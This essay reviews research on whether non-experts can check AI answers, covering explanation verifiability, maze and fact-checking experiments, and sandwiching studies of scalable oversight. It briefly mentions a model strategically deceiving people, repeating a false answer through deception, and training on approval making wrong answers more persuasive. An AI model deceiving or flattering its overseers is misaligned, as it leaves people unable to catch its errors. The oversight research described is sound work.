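People who lack the expertise for a task usually hire someone who has it, and increasingly they give the work to AI models. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (trying to make AI systems do what people intend), doubts that this goes well when the client cannot judge the result. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he gives the example of a desk and screen that hold a person's neck at a bad angle without the person noticing. Hours later the neck hurts, and it takes some thought to trace the pain back to the desk. Buyers who haven't noticed the fault don't consider it when choosing a desk, so manufacturers have little reason to fix it.

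Training an AI model on people's ratings rewards it for winning approval, much as a seller is rewarded for making sales. Trial and error doesn't help a client who doesn't notice a failure, because they can't ask for it to be corrected.

Readers can check a scientific paper for signs of invented data or selective statistics, but the paper alone may not contain enough information to show whether its result is right. Wentworth gives the example of an imagined paper claiming that a protein called FoxO mediates inflammation during skull surgery.

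Wentworth argues that delegating a system's alignment is unsafe if people's survival depends on a single property of the system that they cannot check, even if most other properties are easy to check. Possible examples include whether the system strategically deceives people and whether it builds another AI system. Wentworth still thinks outsourcing most alignment research to AI has a real chance of working, but does not expect it to usually work.

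Readers of the essay objected that anyone can tell whether a water bottle leaks without knowing how to make one. One of them added that the case for delegation only requires checking to be easier than doing, not easy in itself. Both points are correct, but checking can be easier than doing and still be too hard for the person checking. Judging the argument about Ana's contract takes less legal knowledge than writing a correct one, but still more than Ana has.

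People rely all the time on experts whose work they can't judge. No passenger can evaluate the design of an aircraft's wing, and probably no single engineer could check every part of the plane. Passengers can instead rely on knowing that airliners rarely crash, that regulators test new designs, and that rival manufacturers would be glad to publicise a fault. Tests can be especially powerful when the result is visible. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, while a layperson can quickly check whether it works. A layperson would not notice a security hole, but a company can hire people to attack the site and see whether they get in.

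Some of this carries over to AI models, which are easier to test than human experts. A developer can put ten thousand questions with known answers to a model in an afternoon, which would be impractical with a surgeon.

Track records carry over less well to AI models. A surgeon's record is informative because the surgeon remains the same person and somebody eventually learns whether the patients recovered. A developer may replace a model within months, and the new model may make different mistakes. Nobody learns whether much of a model's advice was right, so its record consists of approval from people who could not judge the advice. A good record can also hide the risk of a rare disaster. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, one reader gave the example of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which professional investors considered an excellent investment until it collapsed.

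Tests work best where an experiment or a formal rule can show that the model is wrong. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about handing over to AI the alignment research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods. He hopes this work will then help with more conceptual research, which is harder to judge.

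Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that the difficulty is somewhat less worrying because other fields share it, and companies that want to automate those fields will spend heavily on solving it. The essay adds that mistakes in those fields may matter less and that the solutions may arrive too late for alignment. A more pessimistic reader's comment on the essay argues that people can measure progress in AI capabilities by revenue or, later, by the output of chips and electricity, but can evaluate alignment only through their own fallible judgment. That claim seems too strong for alignment work that makes testable predictions, but about right for other alignment work.

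Comparing competing models helps only if they make different mistakes and the user can tell which one is right. Models from different companies may still repeat the same falsehood because they were trained on the same texts. If two models give well-written but conflicting answers about Ana's contract, she may simply prefer the one that says she owns the land. But if one answer points to the $500 and names the rule for options, she can look up that rule.

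## Whether an explanation helps its reader tell right answers from wrong ones

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. This is a general reason why a rule that Ana can look up helps her more than good writing does. An accurate account of how the model works may help an engineer repair it, but a user can't tell from that account whether to accept a particular answer.

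Two of their examples use the same kind of explanation, in which the model highlights the words that support its answer. In the first, a model is asked where Albert Einstein was born. It answers "Ulm" and highlights the words in a trusted biography that name the town, so a reader can confirm the answer at a glance. In the second, the model classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects and the theme, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. A reader who looks only at the highlights will probably accept the wrong answer. To be sure of the answer, a reader has to read the whole review, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

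Fok and Weld ask whether a person and a model together do better than either would alone. Checkable answers make this possible even with a poor model. Suppose a person working alone is right on 80% of questions and the model on only 10%, but the explanations always let the person tell whether the model's answer is right. The person keeps the model's right answers and works out the rest, so together they are right on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of questions. With a strong model, good results don't show that the person checked anything, because someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time.

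Fok and Weld's review of earlier studies covers 29 tasks. In 21 of them, people could not use the explanation to verify the answer, and the person and model together did not outperform both the person alone and the model alone. In five, people could verify the answer from the explanation, and the team did outperform both. In the other three, teams did well without a checkable explanation, but they also did well with just the model's answer and its stated confidence. The pattern may be so tidy partly because Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable after the results were known. Experiments that vary the effort needed to check an answer are a better test.

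### Mazes with cheap and costly explanations

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran maze experiments with 731 online workers. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct, and a simulated AI suggested which to choose. In most of the experiments, the AI was right in 80% of the mazes. Some participants also saw the suggested path drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

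The drawn path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, but in mazes of 50 by 50 squares it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. This fits an account in which people weigh effort against reward. Following a drawn path takes much less work than solving a large maze, but only a little less than solving a small one.

The form of the explanation also changed how much effort it took to check. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contain the same information as a drawn line, but the reader has to trace every word onto the maze. People who received written directions relied on wrong suggestions as much as people who received no explanation. The easiest form to check was a path that turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. The group was small, and the path can turn blue only if something has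 already found the mistake. A simple program can detect a crossed wall without solving the maze, but no such program exists for most of what people ask a language model.

In an experiment with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. Vasconcelos said in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* that the aim is also "encouraging people to engage with the explanation". For a developer who pays raters by the task, the experiment suggests that overreliance depends partly on the pay.

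Even with a maze, checking the explanation can confirm the AI's answer but can't refute it. Fok and Weld point out that a path through a wall shows that the explanation is wrong, but another path to the same exit may still exist. A reader who rejects the explanation still has to solve the maze to find out whether the answer is right.

### Hard because long, hard because uncertain

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found what looks like the opposite pattern, in which explanations helped on easy decisions but not on hard ones. They asked 200 people with university degrees to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A model suggested an answer, and about half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for and against that suggestion.

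The analysis focused on 14 biographies that the model got wrong. The researchers rated each one's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it without AI help. On the easy biographies, people who saw highlights accepted the wrong suggestion less often than people who did not. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies people with highlights accepted the wrong suggestion slightly more often. The change with difficulty was statistically significant for agreement with the model (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118), so the evidence is modest. With or without highlights, people did worse on these biographies than they did with no AI help.

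"Hard" means different things in the two studies. A large maze takes a lot of work to solve, but it has one definite answer, and a drawn path removes most of the work. A biography that mentions both operations and lectures takes no longer to read than any other, but it supports two answers, "surgeon" and "professor". Highlighting the lectures shows why the model chose "professor" but gives the reader no way to rule out "surgeon". Both results therefore fit Fok and Weld's claim.

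Checking the four pages of advice about a blood thinner takes a lot of work and also requires an uncertain judgment. A page number would make it much quicker to find the relevant passage in a cited trial, but a list of the facts that influenced the model would do little to settle whether the risk of bleeding outweighs the risk of a stroke.

### A score for error verifiability

Overreliance is an incomplete measure, because a reader who rejects every answer shows no overreliance. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that counts both accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. The score measures error verifiability, which is how well an explanation lets its reader tell a right answer from a wrong one.

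A reader, either a person or a model, judges answers in two settings. In the answer-only setting, the reader sees the question and the answer. In the answer-plus-explanation setting, the reader also sees the explanation. The researchers then sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the reader accepted it in the answer-only setting.

| The answer is | Without the explanation, the reader | A good explanation |
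|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted it | Exposes the error |
| Wrong | Rejected it | Leaves the doubt in place |
| Right | Rejected it | Removes the doubt |
| Right | Accepted it | Leaves the approval in place |

For each cell, v is the share of answers that the reader judges correctly with the explanation. The balanced score is the plain average of the four:

v_bal = ¼ [v(wrong, accepted) + v(wrong, rejected) + v(right, rejected) + v(right, accepted)].

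If a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, a reader who accepts every answer appears to be 90% accurate. But this reader judges every right answer correctly and misjudges every wrong one, so the cells score 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the average is 0.5. The average would be the same if the model were right only 10% of the time. Tossing a coin also gives 0.5 on average. So does ignoring the explanations and repeating every answer-only verdict, which gives 0, 1, 0 and 1.

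A score can be above 0.5 even if the explanation didn't help. For example, a second reader who sees only the answers and judges 80% of each cell correctly would score 0.8. In most of Zhu and colleagues' tests, the same models gave both verdicts, but they wrote a short reasoning text before the answer-only verdict and none before the verdict with the explanation. Some of the score may therefore come from judging the answer a second time in a different way. The most informative comparisons are between two explanations of the same answer.

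### Nineteen students and three models

Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge answers to 40 competition mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Each student judged eight answers with an explanation and eight without, with at most four minutes for each and no scratch paper. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation.

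The drop is too small to show that the explanations did harm. It amounts to about four judgments, since each setting had at most 152. The students had also passed an entrance test in which they judged model solutions to similar problems. People who can work out an answer in their heads need an explanation less than most people do, so the result is weak evidence about non-experts.

Results from the three models that served as readers (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) suggest how explanations affect a reader who starts out weaker. When the models had to answer at once, they correctly judged 55.0% of answers without explanations and 84.8% of answers with them. When they could reason first, they correctly judged 85.0% of answers without explanations, so in this test reasoning first helped them about as much as an explanation did.

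All the other results in the paper come from these three models, because collecting that many human judgments was impractical. The researchers chose the settings in which the models agreed best with the students. Agreement was moderate, at 0.48 without explanations and 0.50 with them, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This comparison covered only one kind of mathematics, and the researchers did not compare the models with people on factual questions.

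### What training did to the score

Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through training to see whether ordinary training makes explanations more useful. The base model has only learned to predict text. It then learns to imitate example answers in fine-tuning, and to favour the responses raters prefer in preference optimisation. The table gives the results for Tulu on grade-school mathematics. Its last four columns show the share of verdicts that were correct once the reader had the explanation.

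| Stage | Answers right | v_bal | Wrong, accepted at first | Wrong, rejected at first | Right, rejected at first | Right, accepted at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Fine-tuning | 66% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Preference optimisation | 82% | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Final | 88% | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

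Zhu and colleagues conclude that accuracy rises during training while verifiability changes little. Their detailed figures show slightly more improvement in verifiability than that suggests. Across two models and four tests, the final version scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher than the base version in all eight comparisons.

Most of the gain came from readers recognising right answers more often. But in all eight comparisons, readers of the final model's explanations were more likely to drop their doubts about a wrong answer. Preference optimisation contributed to this. After that stage, readers kept a smaller share of their correct doubts than after fine-tuning in all eight comparisons, and in six they also caught fewer of the wrong answers they had accepted at first.

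The researchers suggest that preference optimisation makes all responses more fluent and so removes the cues that would help readers spot a wrong one. Bowkis and colleagues predicted something similar about training on human approval. Another possible cause, which the experiment does not separate from the first, is that as a model improves, its remaining errors are increasingly on difficult questions, and readers do worse on those whatever the explanation looks like.

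### Do stronger models explain better?

The same problem affects the comparison between models. Zhu and colleagues tested seven, all older than the leading models of late 2026, and report that the most accurate tended to score lowest. On grade-school mathematics, three small models scored between 0.76 and 0.80, while DeepSeek-V3, Grok-4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 scored between 0.57 and 0.65.

Those four made few mistakes in grade-school mathematics. Each test had 200 questions, and DeepSeek-V3 got only about eight wrong on this one, so half of its balanced score depends on those few answers. Llama 4 Maverick is also a clear exception, since it was right on 90% of the competition problems and had the highest score of the seven models on them (0.83). Qwen3 is a poor example of scale because the version tested has only about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), roughly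 as many as the small models.

The general-knowledge test MMLU gives firmer evidence because all four models made more mistakes on it. Grok-4 got about 57 of the 200 questions wrong. When readers had correctly rejected one of its wrong answers, they still rejected it after seeing the explanation only 20% of the time, compared with 84% for Tulu. Harder questions may account for part of this gap. The result is still worrying for a developer who wants people to catch a strong model's mistakes, even though the readers were models.

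Choosing among several responses did not reliably help either. Zhu and colleagues had models write several answers to each question and tried nine ways of picking one, such as taking the shortest. When they picked the answer that Tulu gave the highest probability of being right, Tulu's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 8.8 percentage points, but its verifiability score rose by only 0.006.

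### Rewriting the explanation

Zhu and colleagues then kept each answer fixed and had a model rewrite only the explanation, which removes the problem of harder questions. One rewrite put the solution into numbered steps, one made the wording formal and consistent, and one cut repetition and filler. On grade-school mathematics, all three styles lowered the score for all three models tested, by up to 0.08. On competition mathematics and factual questions, the effects were small and went in both directions.

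Adding expressions of doubt did not help much either. The researchers measured each model's confidence in three ways, including asking it for a number, and rewrote its least confident explanations to sound uncertain. In most tests the best policy was to hedge all of the explanations or none, and the gain was typically below 0.02. Hedging only some would have worked best if low confidence had picked out the wrong answers, so the models' confidence was often a poor guide to their errors.

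Two other methods gave consistent gains because they added something the original explanation lacked. For mathematics, the rewriting model compared the solution with several alternative solutions to the same problem, noted where they differed, and rewrote the explanation to make the doubtful steps visible. This raised the score for all three models on both mathematics tests, by 0.02 to 0.08.

The comparison method did not work reliably on factual questions. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because calculations can reveal inconsistencies, while each factual claim has to be checked against something outside the text. Another reason may be that systematic errors recur from one attempt to the next.

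On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw confident but false answers, comparison made it harder to catch the errors that readers had missed at first. The share caught fell from 42% to about 20% for Tulu, and it also fell for the other two models. This is probably because several attempts repeated the same misconception and their agreement looked like confirmation.

For factual questions, the researchers used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a fact-checker. The rewriting model split the explanation into claims, the fact-checker judged each one, and the rewriting model inserted a visible note beside any claim the fact-checker judged false or could not verify. This raised the score for all three models on both factual tests, by 0.03 to 0.09. On general-knowledge questions answered by Llama 3.1, readers caught 51% of the wrong answers they had accepted at first, up from 29%.

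Like the blue line in the maze, these notes direct the reader to the mistake, but the reader then depends on the fact-checker. Someone who can't judge the original claim may not be able to judge the note beside it either. Nearly half of the errors also still got through. A user might reasonably ask why the stronger model didn't answer the question itself. The study didn't test either method on people, so it is unclear whether a reader would check a flagged claim or simply believe the flag.

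### Showing the steps as a graph

Unlike these rewriting tests, the study in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used only human readers. The researchers showed 125 undergraduates four- to seven-step solutions to grade-school word problems. Most contained a planted error, such as a wrong operation, a missing step or a number that did not match the problem.

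One group read plain text. The other three used interactive pages with the problem and a summary of its numbers on the left and the solution on the right. Each quantity had the same colour on both sides. One version showed the text a step at a time, another looked like simple program code, and the third drew the steps as a graph, with lines connecting each result to the numbers it came from.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
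|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

The differences in time between formats were not statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result for verdicts, faulty steps and time (H = 13.12, p = 0.004), which is almost certainly wrong for at least one of them. Their separate comparisons with plain text differ, and they support the gains in the first two columns.

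A larger problem with the verdicts is that nine of the ten solutions each participant saw were flawed. Somebody who rejected everything without reading would have been right 90% of the time, more often than any group in the table. The researchers chose this mix to cover nine types of error without tiring people, but it left only about 31 readings of a correct solution for each format, too few to say much about how often people rejected correct solutions. The column for faulty steps is more convincing, because a person who rejects everything still has to find the error.

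### Why layout helped and restyling did not

Like Zhu and colleagues' numbered steps, the graph presented the same reasoning as the plain text. The results probably differed partly because the readers were different. A person checking a long block of text has to remember where each number came from or scroll back to find it. A graph and a fixed colour for each quantity reduce that work, as the drawn path does in a maze. A language model receives the whole text at once and gains nothing from a second panel.

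The students also already knew enough to check the solutions. An undergraduate who sees the right numbers side by side can tell when a solution to a grade-school math problem adds instead of multiplying. Putting Ana's contract into a graph would make the dates and premises easier to follow, but she would not learn from it that options have their own rule. The graph would also leave out the $500 if the explanation never mentioned it.

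Differences in scoring may also explain part of the gap between the studies. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, numbered steps made readers of Llama's competition solutions more suspicious in general. They caught about six percentage points more of the wrong answers but accepted about four points fewer of the right ones, so the balanced score rose by only 0.012. If nine answers in ten had been wrong, as in Zhou and colleagues' study, the same change would have raised plain accuracy by about five points. Suspicion alone cannot explain why people who used the graph found the faulty step so much more often, but it may explain part of why they judged the answers more accurately.

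A direct test would give the same readers both kinds of change, include equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and use errors that models had made on their own. Until someone runs such a test, the safest reading is that a good layout makes checking easier for people who can already do it.

### Evidence that the reader can open

An explanation can also point its reader to evidence from outside the model. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested how 208 online participants used such evidence. Each participant saw eight factual claims, each with a model's verdict and the model's stated certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two documents on the same page, and had to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

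One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. The model labeled this false. According to one of the documents, the claim came from a shortened quotation, and the full version said a well-placed windmill could produce that much energy in three years or less. A reader who opened the document could compare the model's explanation with the quotation.

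One group received reasons for the verdict, another received reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a third received only a restatement of the verdict and the certainty.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |

People in all three groups distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones about equally well, with a gap of 37 to 39 percentage points. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often they used the model's verdict. People without an explanation were much more likely to open every document, so the explanations may have saved some reading without making decisions noticeably worse. Several participants described the explanations as useful summaries, and one reported spotting "errors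 in the AI's logic" by reading them.

Participants named the documents as a basis for their decision in 68% of cases, more often than any other source of information. Only three of the 208 participants never opened a document. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, between 10% and 28% of people followed links to outside sources. More people probably opened the documents here because they were on the same page, although the task and its instructions may also have encouraged it.

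The study does not show how much the documents improved decisions, because every group could open them. People still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts, even though they could open the evidence with one click. The task was also easier than ordinary research in one respect, because the researchers had already found two relevant documents for each claim and told participants to treat them as reasonably reliable.

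The researchers left out the sources' names so that familiar names would not sway participants. Many complained about this, and some tried to guess the quality of a source from its style. They often took statistics as a good sign, even though they could not know where the numbers came from.

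## Experiments in which non-experts supervise a more capable model

If nobody in an experiment can judge a model's answers, nobody can tell whether the people supervising it succeeded. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Ajeya Cotra, 2021) proposed a way around this problem. Cotra suspected that the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, contained enough about symptoms and remedies for it to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but the model tended to write like a random internet user. Getting the better advice out of it, and knowing that the advice was better, looked like a small version of the problem of supervising models that outperform everyone.

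Cotra suggested placing the model between two groups of people, one that knows less about the task than the model and one that knows more, and called this "sandwiching". For example, people who can't code would try to train a model to write short programs as well as it does after training by software engineers. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the idea into a procedure:

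1. Researchers choose a task for which the model has most of the necessary knowledge but doesn't use it reliably, and on which experts do better.
2. Non-experts work with the model, using whatever method the researchers want to test, until they are satisfied with its performance.
3. Experts review the result and compare it with what they get by supervising the model themselves.
4. If the non-experts fell short, the researchers change the method and start again.

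Until the third step, the non-experts may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. For example, people supervising a medical model could not consult medical journals. This rule simulates a future in which a model has knowledge that no textbook contains. If a method repeatedly passes the experts' review under these conditions, it might also be trustworthy where no experts exist.

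*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies this design to writing software requirements. Experts rate how close the result comes to what a non-expert user wanted.

### The first test, in 2022

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, simplified the design for their first experiment. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and the researchers used published answer keys in place of the experts. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, far weaker than today's models.

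Five people answered exam questions from MMLU, and another five answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words. Each story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages. Participants could ask the model anything, and they could reset the conversation to see whether it repeated its answer. After each question they saw the correct answer, which a real supervisor would not have.

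| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best automatic method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored much higher than either the model or the people did alone, but these averages come from four people per test. Bowman and colleagues left out two participants, one who scored 84% on the exam questions without help and one who scored 89% on the story questions. The design requires people who do worse than the model on their own, and these two outperformed it. The researchers acknowledge that excluding such people also makes it harder to see when the model's help is useless.

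The participants were also overconfident. When their combined confidence in an exam answer reached the maximum of 99%, the answer was right 81% of the time. Some had accepted confident but false claims from the model that they had no way to check.

### How much of the gain came from supervision

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts of these conversations. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. This suggests that cross-examining the model may not have been the main way people gained from it.

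Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have followed a simpler strategy for at least part of the time, answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. A rough calculation shows how much this could achieve. Suppose a person knows a share k of the answers and guesses the others from four options. An unaided score of 57.2% then means that

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572,

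which gives k = 0.43. If this person copies the model's answer to the other 57% of questions, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, the total is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. The participants scored 75.4%.

The close match is partly luck. The calculation assumes that people always know when they know an answer, and that the model is as accurate on the questions people can't answer as on the ones they can, though the questions they can't answer are probably harder. Hard questions may also explain the longer conversations, since people ask more when they are stuck. Still, people could improve this much without any skill at judging the model's answers.

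The story questions are better evidence for supervision. Nobody could know the answers in advance, and accuracy did not vary with the length of the conversation. Participants reported searching the story for quotations they had asked the model to provide, or for distinctive words it had used. They were checking the model's answers against a text they could trust, much as the readers in the previous section could open a document beside each claim.

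### Why deferring gets harder to beat

If a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and a model is right on a share m whether or not the person knows the answer, the person's knowledge adds k(1 − m) to the model's own score. This gain shrinks toward zero as the model correctly answers more of the questions the person already knows. With k = 0.43, it is 18 percentage points for the 2022 model, about 4 for a model that is right 90% of the time, and less than half a point for one that is right 99% of the time.

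A supervisor who accepts every answer will be right exactly as often as the model. This is simple deference, and a procedure that is supposed to improve on the model's answers has to beat it. On a question with two options, rejecting one answer means choosing the other. If a supervisor rejects a share d of the model's wrong answers and a share f of its right ones, the supervisor's accuracy is

m(1 − f) + (1 − m)d,

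which is higher than m only if d/f is greater than m/(1 − m). Suppose a careful supervisor wrongly rejects only 5% of right answers. To beat deference, this person has to catch at least 15% of the errors of a model that is right 75% of the time, 45% if the model is right 90% of the time, and 95% if it is right 95% of the time. Against a model that is right 96% of the time, catching every error would not be enough.

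However, people who always defer to the model are useless as supervisors, because they approve every mistake it makes. For each experiment, it therefore helps to know both whether people did better than the model and how often they were right when the model was wrong.

In many earlier experiments, researchers told the adviser to argue for the wrong answer half of the time, so anyone who always deferred to it scored 50%. Recchia and colleagues used a harder baseline, in which the model argued for the answer it had chosen itself. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which a procedure had beaten that baseline. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debates between models made people more accurate and a single adviser did not, but its adviser also argued for assigned answers.

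### Questioning the model

A longer version of the same paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), gives full details of two experiments. The 192 participants in Study 1 were recruited online and answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The researchers chose questions on which prior knowledge would help little. Participants first estimated the probability that each option was correct. They then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, without using the web, and gave their final probabilities. The median time spent on each question was about seven minutes.

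A tutorial told participants that the model was usually but not always right. It also taught them tactics that Bowman's participants had found useful, such as asking for specific facts and resetting the conversation. Each participant got four questions, exactly three of which the model had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

Participants were right on 55% of the questions before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right on 75%, a significantly higher share, so participants would have done better by accepting its original answers.

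Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 (about 38%) of the 192 cases in which the model's original answer was wrong. Their overall score implies that they also ended up with a wrong answer in about 18% of the cases where the model had been right. They were therefore about twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one. Because the model was right three times out of four, that ratio would have had to be more than three to one for them to score higher than the model alone.

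Recchia and colleagues read all 72 of those conversations. In 20, the model gave the right answer this time and stuck to it. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from what it told them, or both. The other 12 included cases where participants made a mistake entering the answer or learned nothing useful. Skilful questioning therefore exposed about one in five of the model's errors. Part of that success depended on GPT-3.5 contradicting itself, and a model that gave the same false answer every time, whether by mistake or through deception, would leave a questioner far fewer contradictions to find.

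Half of the participants also read two arguments by the model before the conversation, one for each answer. They were right on 73% of questions, compared with 69% for the others, but they did not improve significantly more from first to final answer. When the model was wrong, people who had read the arguments were right more often than those who had not (p < 0.001), but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

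The same participants moved less towards the model's answer in general, and their final probabilities were somewhat less accurate overall. Recchia and colleagues think this is because people who had not read the arguments were more confident in the model, which was usually right. Participants did not know exactly how often it was wrong.

Half of the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus, which made no significant difference to accuracy. To earn it, a participant had to question the model so well that GPT-3.5, given the conversation as an example to imitate, improved by at least ten percentage points on 72 other questions. Nobody managed this, although one person's conversations raised the model's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. Because the bonus didn't reward right answers, its lack of a significant effect doesn't contradict the maze experiment in which people accepted fewer wrong suggestions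 when each correct maze earned them more.

### Looking for evidence online

In Study 2, Recchia and colleagues tried to make the conditions more favourable. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain who had already done well on a small version of the task. Over several weeks, each person worked through 48 two-choice questions from the same four fields. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read an answer with an explanation by GPT-4, and gave a second probability. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes and gave a third. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were not allowed to use other AI systems.

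Half of the group also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, one suggestion was to find the exact meaning of the word "klaku".

| | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers | 75% | |
| People with GPT-4's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| People with GPT-4's answer and research questions | 73% | 6 points |
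| People with web search only (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |

The research questions did not help. In the first wave of 67 people, those who received them did slightly but significantly worse (72% against 74%). That difference disappeared in the second wave of 39, when the researchers changed the instructions and added a bonus of $15 for most correct answers. Poor suggestions may be part of the reason the research questions did not help. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong and judged that only 39% would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

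The last row covers an extra group of ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers. On average they did as well as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Someone who always deferred to GPT-4 would score exactly 75%. The scores of people who saw its answers fell in a narrower range, which suggests that many of them mostly deferred. That would have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones. This is a reasonable guess, but the comparison group is too small to confirm it.

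More worryingly, participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after searching the web, even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second wave, which paid more for correct answers. Their confidence rose more when GPT-4 was right, so searching did teach them something. But because GPT-4 was right on three-quarters of the questions, growing more confident in everything it wrote would also have improved their average probabilities.

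Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what people already believe. Participants often wrote that they trusted an answer because they had found nothing against it. One participant, given a wrong answer, found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. Another, also given a wrong answer, checked each of the suggested questions, saw that the results agreed with the AI, and accepted the answer.

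Part of the problem is the explanations themselves, because a wrong answer can contain many true statements. If Ana looked up the claims in the advice about her contract, for example, each one she confirmed would make her more confident in the wrong conclusion. Even an unbiased person could make this mistake by counting confirmed statements without asking which would also be true if the answer were wrong. Recchia and colleagues did not show the same answers to people who expected them to be wrong, so their results do not separate this mistake from a wish to agree with the AI.

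The researchers also tried to teach GPT-4o the skill of the two best performers by training it on 72 records of how they had searched the web, but the trained model did no better than GPT-4o answering directly.

Both studies used models that are now far out of date, participants with little training, and procedures that were about as simple as possible. Recchia and colleagues write that they can conclude little about scalable oversight in general from their failure to find a benefit. Better models might write better research questions, but their remaining mistakes might be harder to find.

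### Dividing the work between people and a model

A supervisor doesn't have to check everything. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, used a model to select the cases that needed a person. They tested 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker that could search the web judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while people recruited online averaged 75.1%. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed.

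On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or lower, a majority vote of several people's ratings was 71.3% accurate, compared with 60.5% for the fact-checker. Using people's verdicts for these sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see the search results and quotations the fact-checker had found, but not its reasoning or verdict, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Showing people the fact-checker's explanation, verdict and confidence led them to rely on it too much.

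This procedure worked better than simply deferring to the fact-checker, but the researchers chose the 62% cut-off after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences, which probably makes the result look a little better than it should. As people became better at the task, the search results stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them perform worse.

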